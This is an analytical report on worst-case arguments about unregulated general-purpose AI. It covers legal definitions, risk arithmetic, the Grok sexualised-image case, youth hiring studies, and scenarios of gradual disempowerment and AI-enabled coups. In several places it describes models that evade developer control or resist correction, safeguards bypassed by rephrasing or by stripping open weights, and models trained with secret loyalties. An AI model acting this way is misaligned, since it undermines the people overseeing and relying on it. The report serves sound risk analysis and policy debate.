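# Worst-Case Scenarios for Unregulated General-Purpose AI: How the Arguments Are Built and Where They Are Weakest

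## What the worst-case argument says

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and scientific reasoning. Chatbots are the best-known example, but the term also covers image generators and AI agents, which are programs that work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. A chess program is narrow AI because it does only one thing. Every general-purpose system contains a model, which is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

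The worst-case argument holds that if general-purpose AI systems keep improving without binding rules or safeguards, serious harm will follow, ranging from the abuse of individuals to mass death or the loss of human control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among its best-known proponents. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* starts from a race between companies to build AI that matches or beats human experts at almost any mental task. Nobody, he writes, knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. The companies' own interests do not guarantee safety, because profit and safety can conflict, as they did with the drug thalidomide. Existing laws may not guarantee it either, because a system cleverer than the best legal team could find loopholes. Bengio does not claim that disaster is certain, but he argues that with stakes this high,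 people who see no cause for worry owe strong evidence and have not supplied it.

Others find the worst case far-fetched. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about definitions, because "unregulated" has at least three meanings and "catastrophic" has more.

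### Three meanings of "unregulated"

In the legal sense, AI is unregulated where no binding rules address the model or its developer. General law still applies, so a person who runs a scam with a chatbot commits fraud even in a country with no AI statute. Laws on models can also cover only some of them. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). In the same bill, the legislature noted that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future.

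A second meaning concerns safeguards, the measures a developer uses to limit harmful use or behaviour. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Developers take most of these measures without being legally required to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, largely as voluntary commitments. So a model can be heavily protected even when no legal rules apply to it. Regulated models can still be poorly protected, because a legal duty does not by itself make a safeguard work, and users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

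The third meaning is free circulation of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot see what they do with it or recall it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the result for everyone else. Access is a matter of degree, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to releases that include the weights, training data and code without restrictions on use.

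An argument about one of these meanings need not hold for the others. Criminals can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which is a good reason to worry about misuse, meaning harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of AI. But this has little bearing on whether a company might lose control of a system on its own servers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, releases open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion. A lack of evidence for an effect is also weaker than evidence that there is none. Still, an AI system does not have to be downloadable to escape its developer's control. Conversely, a new law on developers can do little about copies already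 on thousands of private disks.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected harm from a model by a number that depends on how the developer releases it. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers as less than 1, and open weights as possibly more than 1. The values are their own guesses, but the design seems right, because the same model can be an acceptable risk in one setting and not in another.

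### How severe is "catastrophic"?

The debate covers four levels of harm. The lowest is harm to individuals, such as a fake sexual image of a classmate. Societal harm, such as widespread fraud or job losses, affects many people or institutions but falls short of a catastrophe. A catastrophe involves mass casualties or comparable damage. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale of six grades, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic".

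Severity and likelihood are separate questions, and evidence about harms at one level of severity does not transfer to the next. The United Nations panel describes sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to flattering chatbots, then turns to possible "catastrophic outcomes" from AI in the hands of malicious novices. The deepfakes are well documented, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a novice could start an epidemic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, scores each risk separately for average severity and for the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

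Senate Bill 53 shows what a precise definition looks like. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on one of the largest models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

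- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators chose where to set the threshold. An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, required more than 100 victims. Under the final wording, 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. Human extinction would have more than a hundred million times as many victims. A million separate frauds, or the slow disappearance of an occupation, would fall outside the definition however much they cost, because neither is a single incident. Anterola and colleagues take global cybercrime damage to be roughly $500 billion a year, so a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion,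 even if no single attack came near the statutory threshold. They warn that their annual totals and the statute's single-incident figure measure different things.

Most of the public debate is much less precise than this. Swoboda and colleagues find that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. They also find that an article by Bengio, on the other side of the debate, treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. "Systemic risk" has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risk that results from the widespread use of AI across society, while the EU's AI Act applies it to models that pose risks of large-scale harm.

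The confusion matters because an objection to one level can be mistaken for an objection to all of them. A common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence for one part of this complaint, the claim that such talk has increased investment in AI. Even if the complaint were entirely correct, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would not change the probability of extinction or weaken the case for worrying about a cyberattack that kills 60 people.

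### The chain of steps

Most of the scenarios have a common skeleton:

1. A person has access to the AI, or an AI system has access to the computers, money or people it needs.
2. The AI adds a dangerous capability, something the actor could not otherwise do, or could do only slowly and badly.
3. Someone intends harm, or the AI system has an aim whose pursuit does harm.
4. The actor overcomes the physical and social obstacles, such as a lack of materials or laboratory skill, or accomplices who might talk.
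5. Defences fail, whether these are police, vaccines, software patches or human supervisors.
6. The damage reaches the scale that the argument claims.

The scenarios divide at the third step into misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the AI may do no more than give very good advice. In misalignment, the AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and the argument usually requires a far more capable system, one that can plan, act and resist correction on its own.

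This step-by-step structure suits disasters that happen as distinct events better than it suits gradual change. A profession can decline without anyone intending it, and there may be no moment at which a defence fails. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits scenarios into steps of this kind to quantify them, but does not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

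Even if every step in the chain holds, showing that regulation would prevent the harm requires separate support that a particular rule would break a particular step and that the actor would not find a way around it. A duty to vet customers targets the first step, but works only for models that stay on the developer's servers. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA target the fourth step and do not restrict AI. Someone who accepts the whole chain could therefore still prefer to spend the money on defences. A cheap rule could also appeal to people who doubt several of the steps.

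### What AI adds

The second step compares AI with existing tools. Criminals also use ordinary tools such as kitchen knives and telephones, so we can't infer how much AI contributed to a crime just because somebody used it. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as internet search, already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an influential early statement of the idea, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

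A related term, uplift, describes how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the other means available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) distinguishes several forms of uplift: a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to hit bigger, better-defended victims. An experiment that measures only the chance of success per attack could miss most of the added harm.

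How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones as well as with older technology, so a new release adds little if a rival already offers the same abilities. Senate Bill 53 is stricter. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if the other source is something "other than a foundation model" (the statute's term for broadly trained, adaptable models), so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. A good reason for this strictness, which Bengio and colleagues also raise, is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive releases made some attack a tenth more likely than the one before, every step would look tolerable, but the attack would end up about 2.6 times as likely as at the start.

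### Why the steps multiply

For a chain to end in disaster, every required step has to happen. Its probability is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Murray and colleagues quote a three-step version from Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

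Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a model with some dangerous ability appears within ten years, a 20% chance that someone then misuses it in that time, and a 10% chance that the misuse leads to mass harm. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, which is low even though no single step sounds remote. Vivid stories tend to hide this, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but cannot make it more probable. A rule that halved any one of the three probabilities would halve the total, provided the other two stayed the same.

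Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. Each step's probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. The few people able to misuse the model might also be unusually good at getting past defences, in which case the last figure could be 40% instead of 10%, and the total 4%. A step may also have more than one route through it. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an intruder who can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two routes succeed independently, with chances of 20% and 30%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. Small chances also add up over many attempts. With a 1% chance each, 200 attempts a year produce two successes a year on average. Combining whole scenarios and interpreting experts' stated probabilities of extinction are harder problems, which belong with the question of how much weight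 an uncertain worst case deserves.

Most of the factors have no real figures, so this report does not try to multiply them. For each scenario, from fake images to extinction, it lists the steps and then the evidence for each one. That evidence may be a measurement in the world, a laboratory trial, the judgement of experts, or nothing beyond plausibility. The weakest step is the one with the least support among those the conclusion needs. It is not necessarily the least probable, since a step can seem very likely even though nobody has ever checked it. A weak step also does not refute a scenario. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Identifying the weakest step shows where the next piece of evidence would change the argument most.

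## Harms already measured: sexual deepfakes and young workers' jobs

### The Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into X, formerly Twitter. In late December 2025 Grok gained an image-editing feature that let users pick a photograph someone else had posted, describe the change they wanted in ordinary words, and have Grok publish the result on X. Users needed no skill, special software or private copy of the model. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users inundated Grok's account with requests to take the clothes off real women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions.

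The two main estimates of the volume count different things. Conger and colleagues estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, over a period of nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, also counted images of men and children and covered 11 days. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder reports that they classified 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised with the help of AI. They scaled this up to an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images. They also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, or one every 41 seconds.

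With a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could move it by a fifth. Classification is a bigger worry, because someone has to decide whether a bikini picture counts as sexualised and how old the person in it looks. Software that gets this wrong can repeat the mistake thousands of times. Even half the Center's figure, though, would be 1.5 million images in 11 days. The totals also don't measure the number of victims, since users could alter one woman's photograph fifty times or ask for a picture of someone who does not exist.

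X restricted the feature on 14 January, a little over two weeks after the flood of images began. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to generate undressed images of real people. X could restrict the feature only because the model ran on the company's own servers. If people had been running downloaded copies, X could have stopped them from posting the images on its network but not from making them.

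Several countries banned Grok, and others turned to existing laws. In January 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. Both laws require large online platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, though neither targets AI models specifically. So Grok was subject to fairly strong law, but its safeguards were weak, and regulators invoked the law only after users had made the images. The case is therefore good evidence about safeguards but much poorer evidence about what happens without legislation.

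Apart from the numbers, most of the chain from access to harm is easy to observe. Users had access, the tool could do what they asked, and their recorded requests show what they intended. They needed no materials or accomplices, and the developer's defences let the requests through. The comparison with other tools has the least support. People could already make fake nudes with photo editors and specialised "nudify" apps, so the marginal harm is the 3 million images minus those that the same users would have made elsewhere. Neither estimate accounts for this. Most of the images were probably additional, because Grok removed the effort of finding an app and posted the results in front of an audience, but this is a judgement about user behaviour rather than a measurement.

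Part of this evidence supports a premise that Bengio's argument about the larger scenarios needs, which is that a company's own interests do not guarantee safety. A well-funded developer released a tool without adequate protection against one of the most predictable abuses of image editing, which gives reason to doubt that voluntary safeguards will be enough for more dangerous abilities. The evidence about scale does not carry over in the same way. The harm grew large because users repeated a small act millions of times, and each act was complete as soon as the image appeared, whereas repeating a request more often would not start an epidemic. Some writers argue that small harms can accumulate into something irreversible, but that is a separate scenario with its own steps.

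### Jobs for people in their early twenties

With jobs the difficulty is reversed. Nobody disputes that Grok made the pictures, but economists do dispute whether AI has cost young people work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford economists, is the best-known study. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", a rating of how far a language model could take over or assist with an occupation's tasks. Software development and customer service rank high. The economists compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

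Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, and 89 is 19% below 110. The widely quoted 19% is this gap between two groups of young workers, and does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Few seem to have lost jobs in the usual sense. Young workers left exposed occupations at a lower rate than before, voluntarily or otherwise, but firms also hired fewer new ones.

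Several details fit AI being responsible. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and is absent or much weaker where they use it as an aid. It is also sharpest in the states that use AI most. The gap has also widened, from 15% in data through July 2025 to 19% a year later.

Critics have offered other explanations since the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed US interest rates, which began to rise in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT arrived (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed groups narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. They concede that their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may capture office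 work poorly. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also made little difference.

Three other problems are harder to dismiss, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss all of them:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and something else may have gone wrong for recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021 it falls from 19 to 6, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, then this adjustment removes part of the real effect along with the bias.
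- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020 they had gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones, and they had lost this lead again by late 2022. Some of the later fall could be the tail of the same correction. A simple correction should have stopped at the old level, however, and the gap went on to about 17 points below it.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients are not a miniature of the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Young people may have found work at employers outside the sample.

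The economists themselves call their results descriptive and say that they do not estimate what AI caused.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, is an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, the French central bank. It combines a survey of how firms use AI with administrative records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026, as ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* explains. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* puts the gap between the two groups of occupations at 20.8 points for this age group and 3.8 points for workers over 50. Hiring of young people on contracts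 of all kinds fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in those that need physical presence, so firms did not simply switch to temporary contracts.

The French study also looked at firms directly, which the Stanford group could not do because ADP's records are anonymous. Nearly 600 of about 6,000 firms reported using AI intensively. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*, these firms' hiring of young people had developed less favourably than other firms', but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the differences in hiring appeared, which weakens the case that AI caused them. Firms that were already hiring fewer juniors for other reasons may also be more likely to adopt AI intensively.

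Statistics Canada found no such pattern. Its economists used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the most recent six. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, we would expect hiring to fall more in the exposed jobs. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then. Mehdi also mentions American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration, either of which could hide a modest effect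 of AI or be mistaken for one.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the studies use different age groups and definitions of exposure, and one counts employees while the other two count hires. Household surveys are also imprecise for this purpose. When the Stanford group repeated its analysis with the monthly American household survey, the samples of young workers in particular occupations were so small that the results were very noisy. In the United States and France, young people's prospects in exposed occupations seem to have worsened relative to those of their peers. AI is a plausible contributor, but nobody has shown how much of the change it explains. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, concluded in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It added that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies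 they are making for other reasons.

Causation is therefore the weakest step here, and a better study would have to account for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Grok's users exploited a missing protection, but a model that drafts a junior accountant's report is doing what its developer and user intended. Safeguards against misuse would therefore not restore hiring, even if a better study showed that AI had slowed it.

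Fewer entry-level vacancies are also far short of mass unemployment. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. For mass unemployment to follow, the effect would have to spread to experienced employees, and new kinds of jobs would have to fail to appear. The payroll data show neither so far, but they can't rule out either for more capable models, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict.

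### Does talk of extinction distract from these harms?

Some critics of the worst-case argument look at harms like these and conclude that the debate has its priorities upside down. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. It circulates mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and open statements, where people rarely spell out every step. Spelled out, it needs something like the following premises:

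1. AI is harming people now, and these harms deserve attention, money and legislation.
2. The supply of all three is limited, so whatever extinction receives, present harms lose.
3. Talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it makes their products look powerful, attracts investment and steers regulators towards hypothetical dangers.
4. The danger of extinction is too speculative to justify these costs.

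The conclusion is that people should talk much less about extinction.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is one of the most prominent advocates of focusing on the harms AI already causes. In March 2023 several thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru replied in a joint statement with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on an earlier critique of language models. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future risks and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, spreading synthetic media widely and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force companies to document their training data and make clear when material is synthetic.

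The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that if governments come to see AI as an all-powerful machine, they will compete to develop and control it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that the focus on doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves out the communities that AI affects today.

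Events since then have given this side stronger evidence. Three million sexualised images would almost certainly fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53. A critic can fairly say that legislators trying to regulate the most advanced AI wrote a statute that does nothing for the women in those pictures. The reply is that legislators can pass more than one law. The British and European investigations of X used platform laws, which legislators had passed despite years of debate about extinction.

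The third premise is mainly a causal claim, and Swoboda and colleagues reply that the part about investment lacks evidence. This seems right, since investors have another obvious reason to fund AI companies, which is that they expect a profit. But the reply does not refute the point about who gets to speak, because that point does not depend on investment, and a debate about hypothetical superintelligence does favour people with technical credentials.

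Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments (with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance) with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which is evidence against the premise that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

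This is strong evidence against the version of the argument in which the public has room for only one fear at a time. It is weaker evidence against the version that Gebru and the *Nature* editorial have in mind. A person can easily take on another worry, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days and a foundation has a fixed budget. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much weaker exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were members of the public, not ministers or editors. Ordinary people could keep caring about deepfakes while officials spend their scarce time on something else.

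So the second premise most needs better evidence, at least where institutions are concerned. Researchers could get some of it without an experiment, by counting the hearings, bills and research grants that dealt with present harms before and after spring 2023, when warnings about extinction reached the front pages. A drop would support Gebru's side. If work on present harms and work on extinction grew together, the likelier explanation would be that fear of extinction draws attention to present harms.

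## The slow scenario: people gradually lose influence

Present harms might grow into an existential catastrophe, although the dispute about distraction treats the two as rivals for attention. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative route is a series of smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience, its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor have a large combined effect.

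In a related argument, gradual disempowerment, people keep handing work and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer influence the economy or the government. There is no final shock, and people may live in comfort while this happens. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the other.

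### How small disruptions could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has failed because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Fake material is so common that people struggle to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and telephone networks. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens censor themselves. Civilisation survives all of this until attackers use AI to knock out power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts then escalate into larger wars.

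The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance spreads through connected parts, feedback amplifies it, and beyond some threshold the whole system changes state. Suppose, with invented numbers, a blackout causes ten new failures a day in other services and repair crews can fix twelve a day. The backlog shrinks and life returns to normal. If unemployment, distrust and damaged networks have already cut the crews' capacity to eight, the same blackout leaves two more failures unrepaired every day. Some of those failures will be in telephones or fuel deliveries, which the crews need, so their capacity falls further.

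This account of fragility is sensible, but the story is a poor test of it. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be catastrophic even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better example would use a shock that people had survived before, such as a bank failure or a regional power cut, and explain why they could not survive it again.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that they are irreversible, because most economies recovered within a few years and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines and loans.

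### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and companies serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking, boycotting and buying elsewhere, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Wages make up around 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending is around 70%. A company that sells coffee has to please coffee drinkers, who can pay because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers to turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in holding that this dependence pushed rulers to become more responsive, for instance by extending schooling and political rights.

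The argument also applies to culture, which has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human believers, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most cultural material, partly to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without a surviving human community.

In the next step of the argument, AI removes the dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and displaced workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. If AI does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, few such jobs may be left. Present labour data show nothing close to this, so the step is a forecast about much more capable systems.

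Competition then makes it hard to hold back. A firm whose managers approve every purchase will be slower than a rival that lets software decide. Employers also owe payroll taxes and must meet minimum wage and safety rules for human staff, with few equivalent costs for AI. Young people who expect a profession to disappear won't spend years training for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. People can lose influence this way even if nobody wants that to happen and each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

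People could also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use language models, suggests that teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI systems do so on their own. If the people on these teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could drift away from human values even though a person signs every document.

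In the last step, weakened institutions fail to correct one another. Suppose automation impoverishes workers and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state depends less on them. If the government also regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect the public, it gains power over what voters hear. Kulveit and colleagues describe both cases as shifting the burden, because people fix one institution by relying more on another that is under the same pressure. Companies can meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

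"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Permanent relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if no one died, because people would have lost their ability to shape the future.

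### A state that does not live on wages

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to a congressional figure that Korinek and Lockwood (2026) use in *The future of tax policy*. They expect AI to reduce demand for human work and conclude that governments will have to tax other things. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks this concern is probably overstated and advises against changing the tax system on the assumption that wages will decline.

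Suppose a finance minister cares only about revenue, and taxes on wages supply 75 of every 100 units the state collects. A health programme that costs 2 units keeps enough people at work to raise wage-tax revenue by 4%, or 3 units, for a net gain of 1. If wages supplied only 10 units and AI companies the other 90, the same programme would bring in 0.4 units, a net loss of 1.6. The minister would then have no financial reason to keep the programme and a strong one to keep the AI companies happy.

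The invented minister is much too simple. Real governments fund pensions and care for people who will never work again, mainly because voters demand it and many officials think it right. The example shows how a state could lose one motive for serving its citizens, but it does not show that the state would stop serving them.

Oil states are the closest historical comparison. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this idea to AI in their "intelligence curse" argument, summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). They argue that rulers who can collect wealth without an educated, productive population have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, makes the same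 comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it obscures the more relevant possibility that a population could live fairly well on state money but have little political power.

The historical evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found no general link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that a harmful effect appears from around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and begun to keep more of the profits. The timing fits the proposed mechanism. Oil states can therefore help test what happens when taxes on work matter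 less. But even the harshest of them needs human soldiers and administrators, so they can't test what happens when nobody needs people at all.

The comparison may also understate the problem in the distant future. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. Taxes on human consumption might then no longer raise enough money.

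### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Dependence on people also protects against coups. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep ministries running and technicians to keep broadcasts on air, and any of them can refuse or warn the other side. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to the dictator could replace those supporters.

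Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this variant in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which focuses on small groups that already hold important positions, such as the leaders of an AI company, a head of government or senior military officers. The paper identifies three dangers. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally instead of following the law. Second, someone involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty, which might persist when people use that model to build its successors or install it in the armed forces. Third, a few people could have sole access to AI that far exceeds everyone else's in strategy, hacking or weapons design, which would be like having a huge expert staff that never leaks secrets.

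A coup carried out with AI is misuse, and it fits the chain of discrete steps better than slow drift does. Only the fourth step changes, because accomplices who might talk are less of an obstacle. The scenario has the least support on physical force. A model can draft orders and break into networks, but holding a capital against a hostile population and a divided army requires large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons, or control of those the army already has. Rivals may also have powerful AI. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far armies automate before anyone attempts a coup.

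Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose three plausible precautions. Developers would train models not to assist with coups, outside experts would inspect the models for secret loyalties, and several institutions would share access to the strongest systems. A rule that confined those systems to a few approved companies could work against shared access.

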